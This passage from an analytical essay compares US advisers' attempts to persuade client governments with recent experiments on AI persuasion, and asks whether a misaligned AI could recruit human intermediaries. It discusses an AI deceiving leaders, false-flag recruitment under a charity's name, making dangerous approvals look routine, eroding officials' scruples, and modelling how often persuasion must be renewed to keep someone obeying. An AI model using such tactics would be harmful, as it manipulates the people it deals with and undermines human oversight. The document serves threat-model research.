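According to Metz, the advisers persisted with persuasion because it suited the Army as an organisation. The Army regards ground combat as its real job and wants politicians to leave it alone. In reports to Washington, friendly relations with a client look like progress, while a suspended training programme looks like trouble. Training courses and briefings taught advisers that persuasion was right and effective, and that imposing conditions would backfire. A recommended reading list for the Army's newer adviser brigades includes Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Advisers took much the same approach in Afghanistan, whose security forces disintegrated in August 2021 after two decades of American help.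 Metz wrote in Good Authority that month that the military instructed advisers to put rapport ahead of cooperation when their counterparts ignored them.

In a study of small advisory missions, Biddle, Julia Macdonald and Ryan Baker explain the lack of conditions differently. They think the United States usually had too little information and bargaining power to make conditions work, and that the extra troops it sent in 2007 briefly gave Petraeus enough of both. Metz objects that Petraeus had used conditions before those troops arrived. Casey, Petraeus's superior in 2004, had at least as much leverage and chose not to use it. This is good evidence that the choice depended partly on the commander, though it comes from very few commanders. Biddle and Metz agree, however, that clients rarely reform without some kind of pressure. Darnton and Metz (2023) continued the debate over the *International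 Security* article in *Correspondence*.

### What did move clients

El Salvador's civil war, which lasted from 1979 to 1992, offers a rare chance to see one client under different methods. Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, concludes from it that strict conditions on aid are crucial to getting a client to comply. In an interview for Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), Ladwig describes how Washington changed course several times:

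| Period | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Carter administration | Used conditions to push for elections | Fair success |
| Reagan administration, to 1983 | Gave aid freely, hoping to build the government's confidence | Too little reform, as the administration itself came to accept |
| Late 1983 to 1984 | Sent Vice President George H. W. Bush with a secret ultimatum | Political reform and an election |
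| Mid to late 1980s | Dropped most conditions | Reform stopped and political violence grew |
| First Bush administration | Tied aid to peace talks and to prosecuting the murderers of six Jesuit priests | A relatively high degree of compliance |

Ladwig later added two countries. In the Philippines around 1950, the United States gave aid only with conditions, while in the early years in Vietnam it gave almost all its aid without them. Across all three cases, according to an NDU Press review of Ladwig's book (2018), clients almost always changed policy when aid came with conditions and never when it came without them.

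This record is striking but has weaknesses. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, points out that Ladwig divides the Salvadoran war into sixteen attempts at influence, only three of which relied on free aid. Salvadoran presidents also struggled to control their own army, so it is hard to know whose response Ladwig was measuring. Hazelton (2017), in *Take the Money and Run*, stresses that Salvadoran elites resisted the reforms and that the government survived through violence against insurgents and civilians, helped by luck. Ladwig's comparison is also weak evidence about argument, because giving aid freely is persuasion only in the sense that the patron hopes for gratitude. A patron who argued brilliantly might have more influence than one who gave generously.

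Berman and Lake, in *Proxy Wars* (2019), similarly conclude from nine cases that clients typically comply when the patron chooses rewards and punishments to fit the clients' domestic politics. The cases range from present-day Yemen to Denmark under Nazi occupation, according to the book's library record, so the pattern isn't limited to American or friendly patrons. It also suggests why a crude threat can fail, since a ruler who would lose office by obeying would rather lose some aid.

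Conditions work less well when a client can turn to another patron. Biddle notes that Iraqi leaders could respond to American demands by turning to Iran, and to Iranian demands by turning to the Americans. Miller (2026) argues in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* that fear of losing partners to China, Russia or Iran still discourages Washington from attaching conditions.

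In the most successful case, South Korea, the United States used far more than persuasion. After North Korea invaded in 1950, it took command of the South Korean army, assigned almost three thousand advisers to it, gave them control of its units' budgets, and took over its personnel policy. It also threatened to withdraw weapons from units that performed badly. By January 1953, Biddle reports, South Korean units held 59 percent of the front line and met 87 percent of the enemy's probes and attacks. Metz (2023), in *Why Security Assistance Often Fails*, attributes this performance to the advisers' control over supplies and appointments. Biddle gives more weight to the invasion, which made conquest a more urgent danger to President Syngman Rhee than his own officers were. American aid and training before the war had achieved little. Because the invasion and the strict conditions coincided,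 this case cannot show how well either would have worked alone.

### Whether a better persuader would have succeeded

Some of what went wrong for human patrons would not trouble an AI that persuaded much better than they did.

| Cause of failure | Would a much better persuader escape it? |
|---|---|
| Advisers spent about nine months in Iraq, at first after only eight days of specialised training | Yes |
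| Advisers needed interpreters | Yes |
| The Army put its reputation and its combat role ahead of results | Probably, since an AI need not share these motives |
| Leaders could not control their own factions | Partly, by persuading the factions as well |
| Commanders profited from corruption | Only by changing what they valued |
| Leaders feared that a strong army would overthrow them | Only if the fear was mistaken, or the AI could hide the danger |

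An AI could stay in touch with an official for years, in any language, whereas the advisers in Iraq left before they could build the friendships their influence was supposed to depend on. Many of the advisers were also underperforming junior officers. But Metz expects that longer tours and better training would help only at the margins. Casey's experience supports this, since he met al-Maliki often and understood the problem well but still achieved little.

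Bureaucratic motives help to explain why the advisers were badly chosen and soon replaced, which made them less persuasive, but they mainly explain why the advisers did not try something else when persuasion failed. An AI with no career or reputation in Washington to protect might behave more like Petraeus, starting with persuasion and then threatening to withhold resources. It would do better than Casey, but it would do so by using penalties, one of the ordinary tools that persuasion was supposed to make unnecessary.

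A commander who lives off the salaries of soldiers who exist only on paper knows where his money comes from, so an adviser has no mistaken belief to correct. The AI would have to make him care more about the army than about his income, or replace the income, which would be payment rather than persuasion.

Al-Maliki's fear of a coup is harder to judge, because it might have been mistaken. His army did collapse when it faced insurgents, as Casey had warned a weak army might, and in 2014 the United States helped push him out of office. Perhaps he misjudged his own interests, and a more persuasive adviser could have convinced him of that. But he had held power for years with loyalists in command, and might have lost it sooner without them.

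If a ruler is right to fear a coup, honest argument can do little to change his mind. An AI could lie to him about his officers, but if they then overthrew him, it would lose its intermediary. It could instead try to remove the danger by winning over the officers. This is more realistic for an AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once than it was for Casey, but the AI would have to persuade many more people, each with rivals and ambitions of their own. The officers would also have to stay persuaded when a chance to seize power came up.

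Events can move leaders to reform when arguments cannot, but the events may have to be extreme. Ukraine was at war on its own territory from 2014, yet Metz reports that its leaders did not reform a corrupt system for buying weapons until after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. For those eight years, the war gave them better evidence of danger than any adviser could have described. An AI might still find an appeal that human advisers missed, but it would probably have to change what the leaders cared about as well as what they knew.

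A patron may not get what it wants even when its client complies. In 1984 American officials used conditions to make El Salvador's government adopt austerity measures. Thousands of people protested, and according to figures that Ucko quotes, the economy grew by just 1 percent between 1984 and 1989. Ucko argues that clients sometimes refuse because they know better than the patron what their country will put up with. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* summarises the political scientist David Lake's view that a client who depends heavily on a patron is less able to make the local deals that political success requires. An official whom an AI had made completely loyal might stop warning it about what the country would not accept, and might be worse at keeping the position that made him useful.

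### How far the record applies to an AI

In these cases, access, friendship and sound arguments, which often work between people who want similar things, achieved little with leaders who had strong reasons to refuse. But no patron was a superhuman persuader, and many of the advisers weren't even good persuaders, so their failures cannot show that a much better persuader would also have failed.

The advisers also used a narrow range of methods. Casey spoke of using "cunning and guile", but the Army taught its people to build trust, and nobody in Metz's account ran a long campaign of deception against a client. An AI willing to invent evidence or pose as someone else could try methods that these cases do not test.

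Patrons also wasted much of their leverage. Al-Maliki feared that the Americans might help Sunni groups overthrow him, and after losing the 2010 election he needed American support to stay in office. But US commanders kept assuring him of their commitment. In Pakistan, Ladwig told Good Authority, Congress tied only about 10 percent of military aid to American goals in 2009. Two years later it put conditions on all but humanitarian aid, but they were so broad that Pakistan could always be said to be making progress. The record therefore contains few examples of skilled persuasion backed by well-used leverage, and an AI that combined the two may be more dangerous than one that only persuaded.

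An AI might also have clients who are easier to persuade. The United States tends to give the most military help to states with weak institutions, whose leaders have some of the strongest reasons to refuse reform. An AI could look for officials with less to lose, or ask for things that do not threaten them. Biddle notes that governments in the Philippines and South Vietnam were wary of making their regular armies more professional but were more willing to do so with special forces units, which were too small to upset the balance of power at home.

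## How far current AI moves opinions and actions

The American advisers in Iraq were a poor test of what a first-rate persuader could do. Since late 2025, researchers have tested AI systems against people much more persuasive than those advisers, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They have also begun to measure whether people act on what an AI tells them, not just whether they agree with it.

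### Against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 6,923 online survey participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups.

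The human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and had good reasons to try hard. The tournament winners came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

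| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems (versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok) moved people about 13 points on average, enough to take someone from 40, mildly opposed, to 53. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none had a larger effect than the AI average.

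This is strong evidence for the argument's first premise, that AI persuades better than the best humans do, at least in text conversations with strangers about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters, and so might someone the listener already knows and trusts. The software also slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The effects were measured straight after the conversation, and most had faded months later.

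### Speed and volume

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To see how much this mattered, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching. A training tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and suggested what the AI would have written instead. The researchers also created a restricted AI that had to reply about as slowly and briefly as a debater.

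After coaching, the debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The unrestricted AI still led them by 4.1 points. The restricted AI's estimated lead over them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI had no clear advantage once the analysis controlled for the number of claims.

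It is less clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That would resemble the mistake in Levy and colleagues' model, where listeners count many messages from one sender as independent evidence.

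If the AI's lead comes mainly from volume, the lead depends on the medium. The AI could make full use of this advantage in long memos, if an official reads them. In a spoken meeting, it would have to talk at a speed people can follow, and might do no better than a good debater.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, complicate the explanation. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. Half of the chatbots had only an instruction to persuade, and the other half also had an instruction to rely on information. Overall, the extra instruction did not help. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. (Points here are changes in the share of people who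 take the chatbot's side.)

They also used an AI to rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive tactics. Heavy use of named sources and numbers had almost no connection with how far people moved. Urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest connection. However, a chatbot may do this more often when the listener already seems to agree.

These results are compatible with the volume explanation, because telling a model to use information can also worsen its style. The restricted AI is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to it. But the restriction changed both speed and length, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that the claims made the difference.

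In Chen and colleagues' work, models differed considerably in how many people they won over. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 16.7 percent of people, GPT-5 14.5 percent, Gemini 3 13.6 percent and Grok 4 10.7 percent, and the order was the same on immigration. A result for one model is therefore an unreliable guide to another, even one released within months of it. In an earlier experiment on immigration, the chatbots' average effect was 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advertisement, but the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots had a whole conversation.

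### From agreement to action

Agreement is useful to an AI that relies on intermediaries only if it leads to action. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 competed to raise money for Save the Children with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

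In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. They recruited 14,779 British adults for conversations of about seven minutes. The AI had instructions to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

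The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used different models and instructions, and some different petitions, so the rise does not show how fast AI is improving.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting it signed, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small verbal commitments to larger ones increased it by 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

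The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. But information did poorly in both experiments, which fits the same pattern, so the large effects on opinion in other studies cannot be used as a measure of effects on behaviour.

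The most important result for the question of loyalty is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them.

The inequality w + s + m ≥ b + c helps explain how this could happen. Nobody pays people to sign a petition or punishes them for refusing, so someone with nothing better to do signs when s is at least as large as c. Suppose that c is 2 because signing requires handing over an email address, and that s is 1.5 for a supporter and 0.5 for a lukewarm person. Neither signs. If a conversation adds 1 to s for both, the supporter reaches 2.5 and signs, while the lukewarm person reaches 1.5 and does not. Persuasion created the same amount of interest in both, but this was enough only for the person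 who already had most of the interest needed. Alternatively, the conversation may have made signing feel easier or more urgent without changing the supporter's values.

Either way, most of the extra signatures depended on an interest people already had before the AI said anything. To replace shared interests, an AI would have to get people who are indifferent or opposed to act. This experiment suggests that current systems are better at getting sympathisers to act. The analysis was exploratory, and the comparison group included people who mildly agreed with the petition, so it does not rule out some effect on people with no prior sympathy.

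This is less reassuring than it may sound, because an AI could pretend to represent a charity or a safety campaign. Many officials would sympathise with such a cause, though few would sympathise with the AI's secret plan. A system that is good at turning sympathy into action is well suited to this kind of false-flag recruitment.

### Hidden aims and money

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly given a side to argue for. They also told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone. A comparison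 group read cards that favoured the same side, so the results measure how much more the AI influenced people than one-sided reading material did.

Participants believed they were deciding how to use real bonus money. In the American version, they could give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

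| Subject | Did the AI change opinions more than the cards? | Did it change a commitment without money? | Did it change what people did with money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes, willingness to sign a petition | No, donations |
| Investment | Yes | No, asking for a financial adviser | Yes, staking the bonus |
| Health | Mixed | No, asking for a health adviser | No, paying for a trial |

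The AI affected spending only where participants could hope to get more money back. This suggests that it changed what they expected to gain, which requires no loyalty to the AI. The donation result looks weaker than the one for Save the Children, but the two are hard to compare because the control group in the Save the Children experiment had read nothing in favour of giving. The health results may also be partly due to the unusually persuasive cards and to a model that participants found repetitive on medical subjects.

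In most comparisons, the AI was about equally effective with or without instructions to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues found much the same when they gave an assistant a list of psychological tactics. The instructions did make manipulation more common. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic with the instructions, compared with 8.8 percent without them. People moved less in the AI's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned other groups. These correlations come from single conversations, so they don't show how well manipulation would work over months by something that knows its target well.

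Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants strengthened their existing views less often on health and public policy, but were more willing to make commitments on both. Akbulut and colleagues caution against assuming that findings from one country or subject apply to another. Results from British survey participants may therefore not predict how a foreign minister would behave.

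### The distance to what an intermediary would do

None of these experiments used officials as subjects, or asked anyone to break a rule, keep a secret or obey for weeks. Participants acted within minutes of the conversation, with no rival trying to change their minds. They lost very little by going along, and even those who donated were giving away money they had just received.

The first petition experiment included a clicking task, which was the closest thing to a test of sustained effort. Participants could click up to 100 times, and each click earned 3 pence for the organisation behind the petition. The AI conversations added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7 pence, and the effect lost statistical significance when one of the eight petitions was excluded. The same AI models had raised petition signing by 12.8 points, so their influence seems to have been weaker when the task was tedious.

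The experiment also varied the bonus that people could donate from, between 50 pence and £4. In the £2 and £4 groups, the AI increased the average donation by 12 pence, or about 4 percent of the money available. An official who risked a salary of £40,000 would have ten thousand times as much at stake as a participant with £4. Donations this small are not a sensible basis for predicting whether people would risk their careers, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as relatively low-cost.

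Reliability is another difficulty. An increase of 19.7 points means that about 20 people in 100 signed who otherwise would not have. That is a large effect for a campaign, which can approach thousands of people. An AI that needed one particular security chief would have roughly a one-in-five chance of persuading them, even if the request were as easy as signing a petition. If it needed the same person to comply on ten separate occasions, and they had a 90 percent chance of complying each time, the chance that they would comply all ten times would be only about 35 percent.

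However, some of the things an AI might try to persuade people to do are easy. An engineer can approve a change to a computer system with one click, and an official can sign a permit in less time than it takes to sign an online petition. These acts differ from signing a petition in what people think they are risking. If the AI can make the request look routine, the petition results may predict what the engineer does better than experiments on sacrifice would. The petition results are a poor guide to what someone does when they know that the act is dangerous or forbidden.

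Better evidence may come slowly. Akbulut and colleagues say they invented the funds and supplements because researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to the people they study. An experiment that tried to persuade civil servants to leak documents would face much stronger ethical objections.

### Why little of this shows outside the laboratory

AI has not visibly changed politics, even if it can out-argue champion debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that these were not very effective. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending, lost heavily, and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7 percent replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those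 stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Foreign influence operations have done no better, according to the evidence Tadepalli cites. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The election results are weak evidence, because the AI was used to make advertisements, while the experiments show that AI does well in conversation. Republicans might also have lost by more without AI. The reply rate is more informative, because it comes from the kind of exchange that the experiments studied. If a campaign texted 10,000 voters, about 170 would reply. Even if the chatbot won over one in five of them, a rate similar to the better laboratory results, it would gain about 34 votes.

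Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Experiments avoid this problem by paying people to listen. Simon quotes an estimate that, once the cost of reaching voters is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary. Simon also notes that in the largest public study, with more than 42,000 participants, tailoring arguments to the individual did little to make them more persuasive. This counts against an advantage that writers often expect AI to have, although Akbulut and colleagues cite other research in which tailoring helped.

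In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people, as well as winning arguments. By that definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, and gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments. Linch also objects that findings about donations of a fraction of a pound may not generalise to real giving.

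The first of two main replies to this scepticism is that experiments, and perhaps most users, do not get the most persuasive output the models can produce. Published studies lag behind the newest systems, and ethical rules prevent researchers from letting an AI lie freely. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human users. When researchers in Zurich secretly used it to post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th. Its accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The two tests measured success differently, so the lies may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that experiments bound by ethical rules can underestimate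 how persuasive a dishonest AI could be.

The other reply is that successful persuasion may be hidden. The Reddit users did not know they were arguing with an AI, and OpenAI can report only the influence operations it catches, which may well be the clumsier ones. This is a fair point about covert operations, but it is weaker for election campaigns, because campaigns and their vendors have strong reasons to publicize a tool that wins votes, and the ones Tadepalli quotes were disappointed.

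Scarce attention is less of a problem for an AI that works through intermediaries than for a campaign. A voter can ignore a text from a stranger, but a hired worker has to read the instructions, and an official who uses an AI assistant every day has already chosen to listen to it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Such an assistant would have roughly the conditions that researchers have to pay for, including time, a willing reader and room for long answers. Elections are therefore a poor test of how far it could influence the person using it. Neither the elections nor the experiments provide much evidence about what that person would risk on its advice.

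## How long the effect of a conversation lasts

An AI might persuade an official months before it needs their help. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with AI systems, debaters or canvassers in their study comparing AI with expert persuaders. Of those who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated their opinions again 5 to 10 months after the conversation, typically after about 10.

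The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers shrank from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, a difference that could easily be chance.

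Hackenburg and colleagues did not register the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants in the policy experiments did not take part. But people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the AI's remaining lead. The small remaining effect also suggests that some people's views did change, because someone who had moved a slider only to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later.

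The AI kept about 14 percent of its effect and the human debaters about 5 percent, even though there was reason to expect the AI's influence to fade faster. Long, rapid messages leave a reader less time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last.

### How fast the effect fades

If the AI's effect had shrunk by the same proportion every month, its half-life h (the time it takes to halve) would follow from the two measurements:

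**1.9 = 12.9 × (1/2)^(10/h), so h = 10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9/1.9) ≈ 3.6 months**

With that half-life, 83 percent of the effect would remain after one month. Experiments with one-month follow-ups found much less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports that among people in Britain who had discussed politics with GPT-4o, 36 percent of the effect remained from one conversation and 42 percent from another. In an American voting experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots moved support for a candidate by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of that shift remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal.

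| | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decay that fits the ten-month result | 83% | 15% |
| Steady decay that fits 40% at one month | 40% | 0.01% |
| What the experiments found | 36–42% in Britain, about a third in the United States | About 15% |

No single decay rate fits both follow-ups. The experiments used different models and different people, which could explain some of the mismatch, and the ten-month figure is imprecise. But even the lowest value in that figure's margin of uncertainty, 0.4 points, implies a half-life of 2 months, which would leave 71 percent of the effect after the first month.

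Most of the effect disappears within weeks, and the rest fades slowly. If 40 percent is left after one month and 15 percent after ten, the part that survives the first month has a half-life of about 6 months. Shorter follow-ups also suggest that much of the effect is lost early. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes. Some discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, which made them feel warmer toward Republicans, but most of the added warmth was gone within a week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) similarly reports an effect of only 0.8 percent on party preferences a week after people talked with the voice version of GPT-4o.

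An intermediary's loyalty might fade as these opinions did. In the running example, raising s from 1 to 4 brought the total to 10, above the 9 needed for obedience. If only 15 percent of that gain remains after ten months, s falls to 1.45, the total falls to 7.45, and the intermediary disobeys.

The intermediary would have stopped obeying long before then. Obedience requires an s of at least 3, so at least two thirds of the gain must remain. With a constant half-life of 3.6 months, the intermediary would obey for about two months. If only 40 percent of the gain remains after one month, and the half-life is constant within that month, they would obey for about 13 days.

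Thirteen days is long enough if the AI only needs a courier to collect one parcel. If it needs an official's help all year, it could try to persuade the official so strongly at the start that enough of the effect remains at the end. To have 2 points left after ten months, it would have to add more than 13 points at the start. Otherwise, it would have to keep renewing the effect.

### Effects that lasted longer

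Some conversations have had longer-lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average. The reduction had not shrunk two months later.

Corbett and Tangen ran a comparable experiment on misconceptions about psychology, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed it. Two months after an AI had corrected the misconceptions, people still believed them less than a control group did. The reanalysis also shows that follow-ups need careful reading, because a persuasive effect is a gap between two groups, and that gap can narrow when the control group's beliefs change as well as when the persuaded people drift back towards their old beliefs.

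Corrections may last because the evidence behind them remains true. Someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory fails can go over the reasons again without the AI, much as the farmer who wanted a dam could look at her dry fields. An AI that persuaded an official with invented evidence could not count on that evidence holding up when the official went over it again.

Conversations that don't correct a mistaken belief can also have lasting effects. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, people discussed free trade or a legal market in kidneys with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. The chatbot appealed to moral principles, overall welfare or emotion, or told stories. Most of the changes in attitude lasted a week, but after seven weeks only the stories still had an effect. Across all the methods together, some change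 remained at eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. If that holds more generally, an AI would be better remembered for telling a good story than for packing in claims, even though packing in claims did most to change opinions in the short run.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people, some of whom had a reflective conversation led by an AI. Those people's scores for intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one might be wrong) rose, and the gain was the same size 14 days later. This is good evidence that the effect lasted two weeks, but becoming more willing to doubt oneself is quite different from becoming loyal to someone.

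Two small experiments found lasting changes in moral judgement, which seems closer to what an AI would need. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. When a chatbot then argued for a milder view of acts that participants had condemned, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for a harsher view, with only 26 people, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

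The results suggest that the effect persisted, but not that it grew. Teng and colleagues describe it as strengthening over time, but the change between the second and third ratings could be due to chance in both directions. The chatbot also nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues say further analyses excluded this explanation, but with 47 people at the follow-up, the size of the effect remains uncertain. The chatbot's overall influence on how severely participants would punish the wrongdoer had disappeared after two weeks.

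In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from fixed rules and the other from the best overall outcome. Each group moved toward its chatbot's way of thinking and was still closer to it two weeks later than before the conversations, but the gap between the groups had narrowed. It fell from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another) on rule-based thinking, and from 0.98 to 0.73 on outcome-based thinking. About 59 and 74 percent of the original gaps remained after two weeks, although the second decline could be due to chance.

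Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign of internalisation. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, and may have remembered some of their answers. A questionnaire from the same researchers may also have reminded them of the chatbot, whereas Kelman's test of internalisation avoided such reminders.

### Weakening and strengthening convictions

An AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and misconceptions, which may be easier than giving them convictions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers instructed it to strengthen some people's existing views and weaken others'. People became less confident in their views when it argued against them, and this lasted for up to 21 days. There was no evidence that people became more confident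 when it argued on their side.

Similarly, the chatbots in the American voting experiment did more to win over a candidate's opponents than to increase existing supporters' enthusiasm. This may be partly because people who already hold a firm view have little room to become firmer. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might succeed where it failed. The petition experiment is a partial exception because its chatbots got supporters to act, despite doing little to increase their support.

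Loyalty is a strong conviction, so these results suggest that an AI would find it easier to weaken an official's commitment to an employer than to build a commitment to itself. Weakening would sometimes be enough to gain cooperation, even if the person cared no more about the AI's goal than before. Suppose that 2 of the 3 points of burden in the running example come from the intermediary's conscience. If the AI removed those scruples, c would fall from 3 to 1 and the reasons to deviate would fall from 9 to 7, so the original 7 points of reasons to obey would be just enough.

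This kind of cooperation is weak, however. The intermediary has an s of only 1 and would leave for a slightly better offer. Someone who no longer feels bound by the rules of their job is also unlikely to feel bound by an arrangement with an AI.

### What renewal would require

An AI that could talk to the intermediary again and again might not care that each conversation wears off. Suppose every conversation adds g points to s, and a share r of whatever has built up survives until the next one. Once the pattern settles, the amount x left just before each conversation satisfies x = r(x + g), so

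**x = g × r / (1 − r)**

The table shows the intermediary's total reasons to obey at that low point, if 40 percent of the gain survives a month. The intermediary needs a total of 9 to obey.

| How often they talk | Every conversation adds 3 | Later conversations add only 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Every two weeks | 12.2 | 9.6 |

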